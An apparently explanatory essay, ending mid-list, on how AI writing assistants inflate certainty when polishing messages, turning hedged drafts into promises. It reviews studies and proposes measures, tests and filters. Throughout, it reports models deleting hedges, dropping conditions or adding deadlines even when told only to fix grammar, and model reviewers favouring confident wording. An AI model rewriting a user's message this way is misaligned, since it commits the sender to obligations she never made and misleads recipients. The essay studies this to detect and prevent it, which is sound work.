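Developers sometimes penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, with a reward based on whether the claims in a caption are correct. Because a model could avoid errors by hedging everything, the method sets a limit on hedges based on the caption's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over the limit. Five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61%. The hedges it counts include "possibly", "perhaps" and "may be", the last of which also appears in "I may be able to". The penalty is sensible for captions, where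 the model can look at the image again. There is no evidence that writing assistants are trained this way, but a similar rule would lower their reward for accurately keeping the hedges in a tentative draft.

### Model reviewers and confident papers

Developers can also use language models to judge responses during training, so it matters how models react to confident wording. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They instructed Claude Opus 5 to write a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each paper while leaving the claims, evidence and results unchanged. Six other models then reviewed the versions one at a time.

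All six models gave the confident version of a paper the higher score more often than the tentative version. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 1.3 times as often as the reverse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 7 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the tentative version of 2.8%. Rewriting the papers as native or non-native English speakers might write them made little difference to the overall scores, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the effect.

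The two versions differed in both hedges and boosters. To separate these, the researchers used word lists and simple rules to add hedges to the confident papers, and had three of the models review the result:

| Reviewer | Hedged version scored lower (% of papers) | Hedged version scored higher (% of papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40 | 26 |

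The remaining papers received the same score in both versions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly lower scores when boosters were removed from the confident papers.

These results may not be due only to a penalty for hedges, because all three models also gave the tentative papers lower scores after boosters were added. Automatic insertions can make prose clumsy or contradictory, and the models may have been reacting partly to that. The papers with added hedges contained 7 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so the experiment tested heavy hedging rather than an occasional "may".

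All six models scored the low-confidence versions below the authors' original text, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the high-confidence versions above it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the originals to the high-confidence versions. Like Zhou and colleagues' raters, the models penalized hedges more clearly than they rewarded extra confidence.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found that confident wording raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence from all six reviewer models, although the experiments were the same. A developer who had such a model grade rewrites without showing it the drafts might reward "I will send the report" over "I may be able to send the report". The study didn't train any models, however, and preference training could have produced the reviewers' preferences in the first place.

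### Advice against hedging

Writers often hear that hedging makes them sound weak, and a model could learn this advice from its training data. It could also learn from before-and-after examples in which the improved version is firmer. Google's "Unhedge" prompt is an example of this view of hedging from a developer.

If models have learned from such advice, then "improve this" or "make this more professional" should inflate certainty more than "paraphrase this". The closest evidence is that Röttger and colleagues found more overall distortion with "improve" than with "rewrite", but this doesn't show that the models removed more hedges.

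The instructions that companies give their writing assistants could also inflate certainty. A hidden instruction to make every message clear and confident would do so even if the model had no such tendency of its own. Belem and colleagues accessed the models directly rather than through a writing product, so their experiments can't show how much such instructions add.

### Which causes could affect "I may be able to"

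The model's estimate of whether the claim is true is the least likely cause here, because the model has no information about the sender's week. The estimate might reflect a general expectation that people usually do what their colleagues ask, but that would be a guess about people in general.

It is harder to rule out that a model chooses the stronger wording because it is familiar. The message's facts are as specific as those of an X-ray report, which might make the model more likely to keep the hedge. But "I will send the report by Friday" is an ordinary sentence that must resemble many emails, and a model could produce it without assessing whether the report will arrive.

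Shortening a message could remove its hedges, but this would apply mainly when the user asks for a concise version. The conventions of business email could also have an effect, because a prompt and definite reply sounds professional, though those of science news wouldn't apply. Preference training could make models hedge less whatever the topic, so it could affect a message as easily as a scientific claim. Advice against hedging is the explanation that fits best, because much of it is about tentative messages like these.

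### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could give the same tentative messages to versions of one model saved after each stage of its training. Some developers publish these versions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used three versions of OLMo 3, an open model, to study factual accuracy. The three were saved after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training and after a further stage that rewards answers a program can check.

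*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) followed four open families of models through their training in a similar way, to study how readily they agree with a user. Agreement with an opinion that the user had stated rose after the base stage in all four, and in one of them it rose most sharply during preference training. The same method would work for rewriting. If the researchers also varied the messages and instructions, each explanation would lead to a different result:

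| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model's view of the claim | Models strengthen "I think Canberra is the capital" much more often than "I may be able to send the report". |
| Shortening | Inflation mostly disappears when the rewrite must keep the same number of words. |
| Conventions of a type of text | The base model already inflates, and does so more in a business email than in a note to a friend. |
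| Preference training | Inflation rises sharply between the fine-tuned version and the preference-trained one, whatever the instruction. |
| Advice against hedging | "Improve" leads to more inflation than "paraphrase", even at the same length. |

Comparing only a base model with the finished product would not show what caused a difference between them. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which made such a comparison for forecasting, points out that the finished model has also had instruction tuning, safety filtering and training in how to format answers. Any of these could be the cause.

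Base models also don't reliably follow instructions written for a chat assistant. The researchers would need a format that every version can handle, such as a few pairs of drafts and rewrites followed by a new draft for the model to rewrite. Each example rewrite would have to sound as certain as its draft, because firmer rewrites would teach the model to inflate certainty. Even neutral pairs might teach it to preserve hedges, so the experiment could underestimate how often the same model inflates certainty when given an ordinary rewriting request.

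Even if certainty inflation rises during preference training, the preferences may not be the cause. The preferred responses often come from other models, and the new model could be copying their habits. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model corrected for its penalty on hedges using Fein and colleagues' method. If only the first copy turned "I may be able to" into "I will" more often than before this training, the penalty would be the likely cause.

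## How to measure a change of commitment in messages

An experiment on what causes inflation in everyday messages would need a way to measure commitment. Studies that measured changes in wording mainly used research findings, medical reports and opinion writing, and none seems to have counted how often a rewrite turns a tentative message into a promise.

### Studies of workplace email

The closest experiment is in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026). In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor, one alone and two with an AI draft they could edit or ignore. Some drafts were direct and others were indirect and apologetic. The participants' emails shifted toward the style of the draft, and more so when that style was foreign to their culture.

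The researchers scored each email by counting markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. That score can't show whether an email makes a new commitment. One AI draft, a request for leave, contained the line "I am committed to minimizing any disruption", and a participant who kept it was making her boss a promise. The participants also didn't write their own drafts for the AI to rewrite, so there was no original level of commitment to compare against.

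*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares people's workplace emails with a model's rewrites of them. The model made the emails more formal and empathetic, and it changed the emails furthest from that style the most. A rewrite that makes a message more formal and empathetic can also change its commitment. For example, "Maybe Friday" could become "I completely understand the urgency, and I will make sure you have the report by Friday."

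### Counting hedges

The simplest way to look for a change is to count hedges and boosters in both versions. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used such a count to study how confidently models explain their verdicts on personal conflicts. Their hedges include "may", "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and their boosters include "clearly" and "definitely". The score adjusts for length:

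net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

"I may be able to send the report by Friday" has ten words and one hedge, so it scores −10. The rewrite, "I will send the report by Friday", scores 0. The increase of 10 correctly shows that the rewrite sounds more certain.

The same count gives equal scores to "I will try to send the report by Friday" and "I will send the report by Friday", because "try" isn't on the list. Only two of the sample messages on the six-step scale of commitment, those for possibility and likelihood, contain a listed hedge. The other four score 0, from "I see that you need the report by Friday" to the promise. A tester could add "try", "plan" and "if" to the list, but the count would then include the "if" in "Let me know if you have any questions".

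Many hedge words have other meanings. In "You may share the report on Friday", "may" gives permission, but it is on the list, so it counts as a hedge. If a model changes the sentence to "You can share the report on Friday", the score rises as though the model had removed a doubt. The matching also ignores capitalization, so the month in "I will send the report in May" counts as a hedge.

Some words need different treatment in different kinds of text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out "should" because it usually expresses an obligation in moral judgments, but it expresses doubt in a message such as "I should be able to send the report by Friday". They warn that their choices might not suit other subjects.

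Adjusting for length distorts the scores of short messages. If a model adds "Thank you for your message" to the ten-word draft and keeps the hedge, the score rises from −10 to about −7, although the sender is no more committed than before. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded texts of fewer than 20 words because their scores are unstable, but many emails are shorter than that.

Negation can reverse a word's meaning. "I can't definitely send it by Friday" contains a booster but expresses doubt. To deal with this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva use a negation filter, which ignores a hedge or booster if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word appears among the three words before it. The filter works on that sentence but fails on others:

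- In "I can't promise that the report will definitely be ready", the negation is too far from "definitely", so the filter leaves the booster in the count.
- In "No problem, I may be able to send it by Friday", the filter sees "No" three words before "may" and discards a real hedge.

Counting hedges can miss a change of commitment, even with a perfect list of them, because a rewrite can add one hedge while deleting another. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but isn't tied to any evidence. In a comparison of 225 argumentative texts, performed hesitancy appeared at twice the rate in models' writing as in people's. If a model turned the message about Friday into "Perhaps needless to say, I will send the report by Friday", the message would still contain one hedge, but the sender would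 now be making a promise.

### Scoring each version separately

A trained classifier can take the whole sentence into account. Belem and colleagues tested classifiers that estimate how likely a scientific statement is to belong to each of several classes, such as "certain" and "uncertain". They combined the estimates into one score, which runs from −1 to 1:

C = P(certain) − P(uncertain)

Using both probabilities catches changes that one alone could miss. Suppose a classifier gives a draft a 10% chance of being certain and a 40% chance of being uncertain, with the rest in a middle class. For the rewrite, it gives 10% and 70%. The chance of "certain" is the same, but C has fallen from −0.3 to −0.6.

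Even with this score, the classifiers detected decreases in certainty much better than increases. One classifier's score fell by a median of 1.03 when the researchers weakened sentences, but rose by only 0.04 when they strengthened them. A classifier can also miss a deleted hedge. In another comparison, a classifier detected no change in certainty between "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" and "The heart is a normal size".

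A newer model can still miss changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano to score each text's certainty between 0 and 1, and it often gave the same score to two sentences that differed by a word such as "strongly" or "potentially". They think the model lacked a reference point for what a higher score should mean.

A certainty score is also a poor fit for messages because a sentence can be unhedged without being a promise. A classifier could score both "I plan to send the report by Friday" and "I will send the report by Friday" as highly certain, since the first states the sender's plan without hedging, but only the second is a promise that a colleague can hold the sender to.

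### Detecting promises in email

Software for detecting promises is older than today's writing assistants. Microsoft Research's *Email overload* describes work on detecting commitments that people make in outgoing emails and can easily lose track of. Phrases such as "I will", "I shall" and "let you know" are useful clues.

The researchers used emails from the energy company Enron and from an unnamed technology startup that they call Avocado. Models trained on one company's emails did worse on the other's, since a model can learn to rely on words such as "gas" that are common at one company. The most successful remedy was to train a network to be good at recognizing commitments but bad at recognizing which company an email came from.

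Such a detector labels a single message as a commitment or not. To find new promises, a tester could run it on each draft and its rewrite, then count the pairs in which it labels only the rewrite a commitment. This should catch a change from "I may be able to" to "I will". But it would probably miss a lost condition, because "I will send the report by Friday if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday" is a commitment with or without the if-clause.

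Comparing two answers also gives the detector two chances to be wrong. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a detector to study chatbots that promise to do something later, such as send a reminder, when they have no way to do it. Human annotators found a commitment in 94% of the replies the detector flagged, but it flagged only 69% of the replies that contained one.

Suppose a detector finds 69% of promises, and we run it on 100 firm drafts and an equally firm rewrite of each. If its mistakes in the two versions were independent, it would miss the promise in the draft but find it in the rewrite in about 21 pairs (0.31 × 0.69), and each of those would look like a new promise. The detector would probably repeat many of its mistakes, so the number should be lower. Tang and colleagues also didn't design their detector for rewritten email. They exclude emails that a chatbot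 drafts for a user because those don't commit the chatbot to anything.

### Comparing the versions directly

The model judge that Belem and colleagues used compares both versions at once, and it matched average human opinion better than a typical person did. However, it rates certainty, which can fall while obligation rises. For example, a model might change "The report will definitely be ready by Friday" to "I promise to do everything I can to have the report ready by Friday". The rewrite expresses less certainty that the report will be ready, but it creates an obligation for the sender that the original didn't.

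The judge's answer also doesn't show how strong a commitment the rewrite makes. Both "I will probably be able to" and "I will" are more certain than "I may be able to", but only "I will" is a promise.

A tester could instead ask a model which version commits the sender more firmly. That may work well, but the model's answers would need to be compared with human ratings. Belem and colleagues validated their scale only for comparing how certain two texts sound when they make the same claim, and they caution that other uses need separate validation.

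### A test with matched drafts

Anyone can test a writing assistant with a set of drafts, a few ordinary instructions and two people to rate the results. The drafts should come in matched sets, with the drafts in each set differing only in commitment. One set could be about the report, and others about a refund, a meeting or a letter of recommendation. For each set, the tester writes the same message at steps 1 to 5 of the scale, from possibility to promise, and keeps names, dates and surrounding sentences the same. If the model changes the "may" version more often than the "plan to" version across many sets, the subject of the messages can't be the reason.

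It helps to put a couple of spelling and grammar mistakes in every draft, away from the words that express commitment, so that the model has something it can fix without making the sender promise anything.

Firm drafts, such as "I will send the report by Friday," serve as controls. A model that made every message vaguer would create no new promises, so it would score highly on a test that used only tentative drafts. Testing it on firm drafts would show that it also weakens real promises. A colleague who could have relied on the report might now pay for a backup.

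The rewriting instructions should resemble real requests, such as "Fix the grammar", "Make it professional" and "Shorten it". Other researchers have published longer sets, such as the one in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which includes "Make this paragraph flow more naturally" and requests to sound more convincing or more cautious. The main test should leave out requests to sound more convincing, because a user who makes one may want a firmer message.

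The request for brevity in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) is more careful than a bare "Shorten it", because it asks the model to make the text "more concise while preserving meaning". A tester who mixed the two prompts couldn't tell whether a difference came from shortening or from the reminder to preserve the meaning. "Shorten it" is the better starting point for learning what happens when a user doesn't think to include that reminder.

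The model should rewrite each draft several times under each instruction, in a new conversation each time, because it can respond differently to the same request. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same story again. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, which was mostly within that ordinary variation. Ten sets of drafts at five steps, with three instructions and three repetitions, would produce 450 rewrites.

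### Rating the messages

Two people should independently place every draft and rewrite on the six-step scale, seeing the messages in random order and without knowing which are drafts. They need to see what the recipient asked, because that can determine whether "I can" amounts to a yes. The scale has a sample message at each step for comparison, unlike the certainty scores that Belem and colleagues asked a model for.

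Asking the raters whether the rewrite kept the draft's meaning would be simpler, but people interpret that question differently. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four researchers judged whether rewritten claims were consistent with the originals. They accepted 81.8% of the rewrites, but their agreement was only 0.25 on a kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

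Tang and colleagues' two annotators reached an agreement of 0.94 when they classified chatbot replies using a written protocol with defined categories. Raters of everyday messages may not agree that well, because it's probably harder to distinguish a likelihood from an intention than to recognize that a chatbot has declined to set a reminder. Still, the contrast is a good reason to give raters definitions and let them practice on messages that aren't part of the test.

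For the six steps, a weighted kappa is suitable because it penalizes a disagreement between steps 1 and 5 more than one between steps 1 and 2. The tester should also report how often the raters gave exactly the same answer, because kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are alike. When two reviewers checked van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited stories, they agreed 98% of the time on whether each edit had changed the intended feature, yet their kappa was 0.00 because one reviewer had answered yes every time. Ratings of a model that almost always preserved commitment could similarly show a low kappa despite high agreement.

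When the raters disagree, a third person can decide. The tester should calculate the agreement between the original raters before any disagreements are settled, because it shows how hard the messages were to rate.

### Checking conditions and dates

The scale misses some changes to what the sender has promised, such as a deadline added to a message that was already at step 5. A separate check can catch them. Tang and colleagues define a commitment by who owes it, to whom, what action they owe, under what condition and within what time. (Their definition also covers how the person can be released from it.)

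Suppose the draft is "I'll send you the report once the sales figures are in", and the rewrite is "We will send you the report and a summary by Friday". The raters would fill in this table:

| Part of the commitment | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The sender | The sender's team |
| To whom | The colleague | The colleague |
| Action | Send the report | Send the report and a summary |
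| Condition | The sales figures are in | None |
| Deadline | None | Friday |

The rewrite moves the message one step on the scale, from a conditional undertaking to a promise. The table shows that it also commits other people, adds work and sets a date. The tester can count lost conditions and added dates separately, even in messages that stay on the same step.

Raters should compare what the words mean, not just look for missing phrases. A rewrite that changes "if" to "provided that" in "if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday" keeps the condition. If the draft mentions Friday in one sentence and the report in another, a rewrite that makes Friday the due date for the report has added a deadline, even though it contains no new date.

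### Scoring 20 rewrites

This table shows invented results for five sets of drafts at steps 1 to 4, with each draft rewritten once using the same instruction. The rows show the draft's step, and the columns show the rewrite's.

| Draft | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: possibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: likelihood | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
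| Step 3: intention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 4: condition | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 20 rewrites, 7 move up the commitment scale, 2 move down and 11 stay at the same step. If we apply the earlier measures of certainty to commitment, the distortion is 9/20, or 45%, and the inflation-to-deflation ratio is 7/2, or 3.5. Three of the 20 messages (15%) become promises.

With so few changes, a single judgment can alter the ratio a lot. If the raters decided that one of the two weakened messages hadn't changed, the ratio would rise from 3.5 to 7. Even if the model were equally likely to raise or lower commitment, nine changes would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 2 about 18% of the time. This result is therefore weak evidence that the model usually inflates commitment.

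The share of new promises is uncertain too. The most familiar formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from about −1% to 31%, which can't be right because a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this and works better for small samples. With p for the observed share, n for the number of rewrites and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

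For p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the model might create a promise in one tentative message out of 20 or in more than a third of them. If 30 of 200 rewrites had become promises, the share would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 11% to 21%. A tester who found no new promises in 20 rewrites couldn't conclude that the model was safe, because the upper limit would still be about 16%.

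These intervals assume that the rewrites are independent. Rewrites of matched drafts aren't quite independent, because a model that mishandles one message about a refund may mishandle the others. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem, since they gave the same requests to several models. They drew whole requests at random, with all the responses to each, and recalculated the result, repeating this 1,000 times to see how much the result varied. A tester could do the same with whole sets of drafts, but would need many more than five sets.

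### Why the average can hide the errors

The average change in the table looks negligible, although nearly half of the 20 messages changed. The seven increases add up to 11 steps and the two decreases to 5, so the average is a rise of 6/20, or 0.3 of a step.

The same sets also contain five firm drafts. If the model leaves three of them alone and changes the other two from "I will send" to "I should be able to send", a drop of three steps each, the total change over all 25 messages is zero. But 11 of the 25 messages are at the wrong level of commitment, and the three new promises are still there. A colleague who cancels a backup because of one of them is no better off because someone else's promise became vaguer.

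Reporting each level separately avoids this. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) used a similar table for opinions in *Stance Drift*. They had a model write an argument for a given position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", then had the same model read the argument in a fresh conversation and identify the position. GPT-5.4 identified the original position 59% of the time on average over 112 debate topics. That average combines rates above 98% for the two strong positions with rates of about 15% for "agree" and 14% for "disagree".

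Liu and colleagues often found that moderate positions became stronger on the same side. If "agree" became "agree strongly" as often as "disagree" became "disagree strongly", the average movement would be zero, even though the model had exaggerated both sides. Their percentages don't apply to polished emails, because their models wrote new arguments instead of editing someone's draft and some of the errors may have come from reading the argument, but the table works just as well for commitment.

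An average also treats every step as equally large. Changing "I may be able to" to "I will probably be able to" counts as one step, and so does deleting the condition from "I will send the report by Friday if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday". The colleague would probably make similar plans after the first change, but the second entitles him to the report even if the figures never arrive.

For this reason, new promises should be counted separately. Suppose one model changes "may be able to" to "will probably be able to" in 8 of 20 messages, which makes those senders sound a little too hopeful. Another model deletes the condition from 3 of 20 messages, which makes those senders responsible for work that they don't control, and leaves the rest alone. The second model has lower distortion (15% compared with 40%) and a smaller average change, even though it is the only one that created new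 promises.

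## Whether instructions and filtering prevent the change

The simplest way to prevent new promises would be to tell the model not to change the message's meaning. A user can write this into her request, and a developer can add it to a writing tool's hidden instructions. Researchers have tested several such instructions on essays, personal stories, research findings and political opinions. Some reduced the changes, but none eliminated them.

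### Asking only for grammar corrections

Asking a model to fix grammar ought to be safe, since the user wants as little rewriting as possible. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this request on essays by 86 university students arguing for or against self-driving cars. The students wrote their drafts in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and revised them after a human expert commented on each one.

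Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model the same drafts and comments the students had worked from. They used five instructions, ranging from correcting the grammar without changing the content to expanding the essay. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When the researchers asked the Claude model for a grammar edit, it wrote that "America is not ready for self-driving cars". "Perhaps" isn't a grammatical error, so a human proofreader would have had no reason to delete it.

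The model also nearly reversed the student's reason. The student argued that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, but in the edited version the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supports the conclusion. The model then added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The new sentence states the conclusion more firmly but limits how long it applies.

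The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it shows that a model asked to fix grammar can remove a hedge, but not how often this happens. The expert's comments may have contributed too, because they could cover claims and reasoning as well as wording. A model given such comments may change more than one given only a draft and a request to correct the grammar. But leaving out the comments didn't make the models' edits more restrained overall, and the models changed the essays' emotional language more without them.

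Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, their use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. These figures describe style, and the main results don't include a count of hedges, so it is unclear what share of the grammar edits made an essay more certain.

### Neutral essays and firm sentences

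Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on the model than among those who had no access to it. This result seems at first to point the other way, because models that make people's writing more neutral might also be expected to make it more tentative.

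A text can take a weaker position and still state it more firmly. "Money alone clearly doesn't determine happiness" hardly takes a side, but it is worded more confidently than "Perhaps money makes people happier", which does. Similarly, if a model changes "I think I'd rather meet on Friday" to "Either day works for me", the sender's colleague doesn't learn that she prefers Friday and is told that she is free on both days, which she hadn't said.

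The increase in neutral essays is also weak evidence about polishing, because heavy users had the model generate much of the essay rather than improve a finished draft. They also chose to rely on it, and people without a strong opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them.

### Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice

A user might instead ask the model to keep the message sounding like her. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested this instruction and two others on 300 first-person stories from sources such as Reddit and recorded oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every story under each instruction: to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", to improve it "while preserving its meaning", and simply to rewrite it.

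The study measured 13 features of style, including sentence length, contractions and first-person pronouns. Under the first instruction, every feature changed significantly in all three models. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't reverse their direction.

The instruction to preserve the user's voice mostly kept the models from adding dramatic emphasis or literary phrases, but was less effective at stopping them from removing contractions, first-person pronouns and function words. Lists of function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of") usually include "may" and "might". The study didn't count hedges separately, but if they follow the same pattern, the instruction would be better at preventing additions such as "I'm absolutely thrilled to help" than at preventing the removal of hedges such as "I may be able to".

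Instructions may have about the same effect whether the user or the developer gives them. For 100 stories, van Nuenen compared prompts in the user's message with the same prompts in the system message, where developers put standing instructions. The models changed the same features by similar amounts either way, with a median correlation of 0.82.

The rewrites did seem to preserve the stories' content, but a high similarity score doesn't show that the hedges survived. Van Nuenen compared the texts using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the originals and the rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Belem and colleagues also found high similarity scores for their rewrites, many of which had changed in certainty. A similarity check would probably pass an edit from "I may be able to send the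 report by Friday" to "I will send the report by Friday" because both sentences have the same topic and date.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The most direct test of an instruction about certainty comes from Belem and colleagues. They added three sentences, one at a time, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
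3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three, certainty distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing, averaged over five models. The first two sentences reduced increases and decreases roughly in proportion, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the third brought the two directions close to balance. In paraphrasing, the overall effect was as follows:

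| Change in certainty | Original prompt (%) | With all three sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Less certain | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| Either | 50.6 | 40.1 |

Both kinds of error became less common, so Belem and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that such prompts rebalance errors rather than prevent them. But nearly one paraphrase in five still sounded surer than its source, despite an explicit instruction to preserve certainty. Some of the remaining changes are probably false alarms by the model judge. The same rough correction as for the earlier rates would reduce the 40.1% to about a third.

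The inflation-to-deflation ratio is 1 for a model that makes two errors in each direction per 100 messages, and also for one that makes 40 in each direction. A developer who looked only at the ratio might think that the third sentence had solved the problem even if many errors remained.

The experiment may underestimate the effect of a clear instruction, because the paraphrasing prompt still discouraged the models from reusing the source's phrases. A user who wants a message polished has no reason to discourage this. The researchers also didn't test the third sentence without the first two, so its separate effect is unknown.

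A more specific instruction might work better. A user could write, "Keep 'may be able to' exactly as it is." The model would then not need to find a replacement that sounds equally certain, and the user could check the result by searching for her own words. But she has to know beforehand which words matter. Belem and colleagues didn't test this kind of instruction, but they suggest that a few examples of faithful rewrites could show a model what to preserve. Google's "Unhedge" prompt uses examples for the opposite purpose.

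### Choosing among several versions

If a model doesn't reliably follow an instruction, a developer can have it write several versions and select the most faithful one. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this method against a prompt to see whether either could stop AI assistance from making writers' political opinions seem more extreme. Their paper, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, is another version of the paper on political opinion writing. The experiment included 769 writers and 2,543 readers, and the models worked from each writer's list of reasons.

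The prompt added 113 words to the usual instructions, including a warning that AI assistance makes opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and an instruction not to distort the writer's position. The models made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the addition and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The prompt may have reduced the effect a little, but most of it remained.

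The other method, reranking, used two reward models that the researchers had trained on readers' ratings from the main study:

1. The writing model produces ten candidate paragraphs.
2. One reward model predicts where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it).
3. The other reward model uses the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph.
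4. The system selects the candidate whose predicted extremity is closest to the writer's.

Extremity here means distance from 50, the middle of the scale. For each candidate, the system calculates

δ = |candidate's position − 50| − |writer's position − 50|

δ is positive when the candidate seems too extreme and negative when it seems too moderate. The system multiplies the size of the error by 0.688 for candidates that are too extreme and by 0.448 for those that are too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme. Suppose it predicts the writer's own paragraph would score 70. A candidate at 80 is 10 points too extreme, so its penalty is about 6.9. A candidate at 58 is 12 points too moderate, but its penalty is only about 5.4, so the system ranks it higher.

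Reranking cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, a 54.6% reduction based on the unrounded figures. However, writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without any intervention.

Röttger and colleagues think this happened because reranking also weakened effects that writers welcomed. AI assistance still made writers seem more confident and clearer, but these effects shrank by 27.3% and 26.9%, respectively. Both impressions tend to go together with seeming extreme, so selecting less extreme paragraphs weakened them too.

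This suggests that selection could reduce certainty inflation, since it made writers seem less overconfident even though it wasn't designed to. A system that selected on certainty directly might do more, but the experiment didn't test one. Developers may be reluctant to adopt selection because users liked the output less. That fall in preference might be smaller for polished messages, because keeping "may" in "I may be able to send the report by Friday" doesn't make the sentence less clear, and a tool could still correct everything else.

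Selection would also be easier when polishing a finished draft, because a tool could compare each candidate with the draft itself. The second reward model had to predict from a list of reasons how a paragraph would come across, and its predictions were off by an average of 9.28 points. It could therefore help to correct the average without being accurate for a particular writer.

### Checking each message

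Belem and colleagues propose having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject it if the certainty has changed. They used a model judge to measure changes, but didn't test it as a filter. For everyday messages, the check would also have to cover commitment, so that it caught a deleted condition or an added deadline.

The judge's error rates in the test with constructed pairs give a rough idea of how well a filter might work. Suppose a model rewrites 100 tentative messages and makes 25 of them more certain, about the rate for tentative X-ray sentences. At those error rates, the filter would miss about two of the 25 inflated messages and wrongly reject about 10 of the other 75. It would probably miss more with real changes, which are often subtler.

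Rejecting a good rewrite does little harm, because the model can try again. But attempts at the same message aren't independent. A model that changed "may be able to" to "will" once may well do so again. Five failures in a row are therefore more likely than the 1% we would expect if each attempt had an independent 40% chance of changing the certainty. The tool needs a fallback, such as keeping the user's original sentence and polishing only the rest of the message.

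The developer must also decide how large a change to reject. Belem and colleagues say the right threshold depends on the use. A filter that rejected only clear changes might let a model turn "I may be able to" into "I can", since their judge rated a similar edit as less than a clear change.

A tool could also let the user decide by showing her the verbs that changed, such as "may be able to → will", and asking which she means. Ordinary tracked changes would include this edit, but it would be hard to find among the others. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the mix of words in an essay changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. Students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When models were told to improve the essay generally, the Claude model's revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. A user looking at that many marked changes might accept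 them all without reading them.

Showing only the changes in commitment would give her less to read. It would also be more specific than the general warnings that failed to change writers' behavior, but neither Belem and colleagues nor Röttger and colleagues tested such a display. False alarms would matter more here than with automatic rejection, because people who see many harmless changes may start to ignore the rest. In the example with 100 messages, the tool would show users about 33 supposed changes, about 10 of them harmless.

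## Whether a model should keep the user's level of commitment by default

The preservation default is the rule that a model keeps the user's level of commitment unless the user asks for a change. A model that follows it won't strengthen "I may" to "I will" or weaken "I will" to "I should be able to." A filter that rejects every new promise is useful only if models shouldn't add promises. Some users would be glad of a firmer message, though, and might find a model that keeps every "may" overcautious.

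The argument for the default has four premises:

- The sender knows what she can do and wants to do, and the model doesn't.
- The sender has to keep any promise in the message.
- A request to polish a message doesn't authorize the model to add an obligation.
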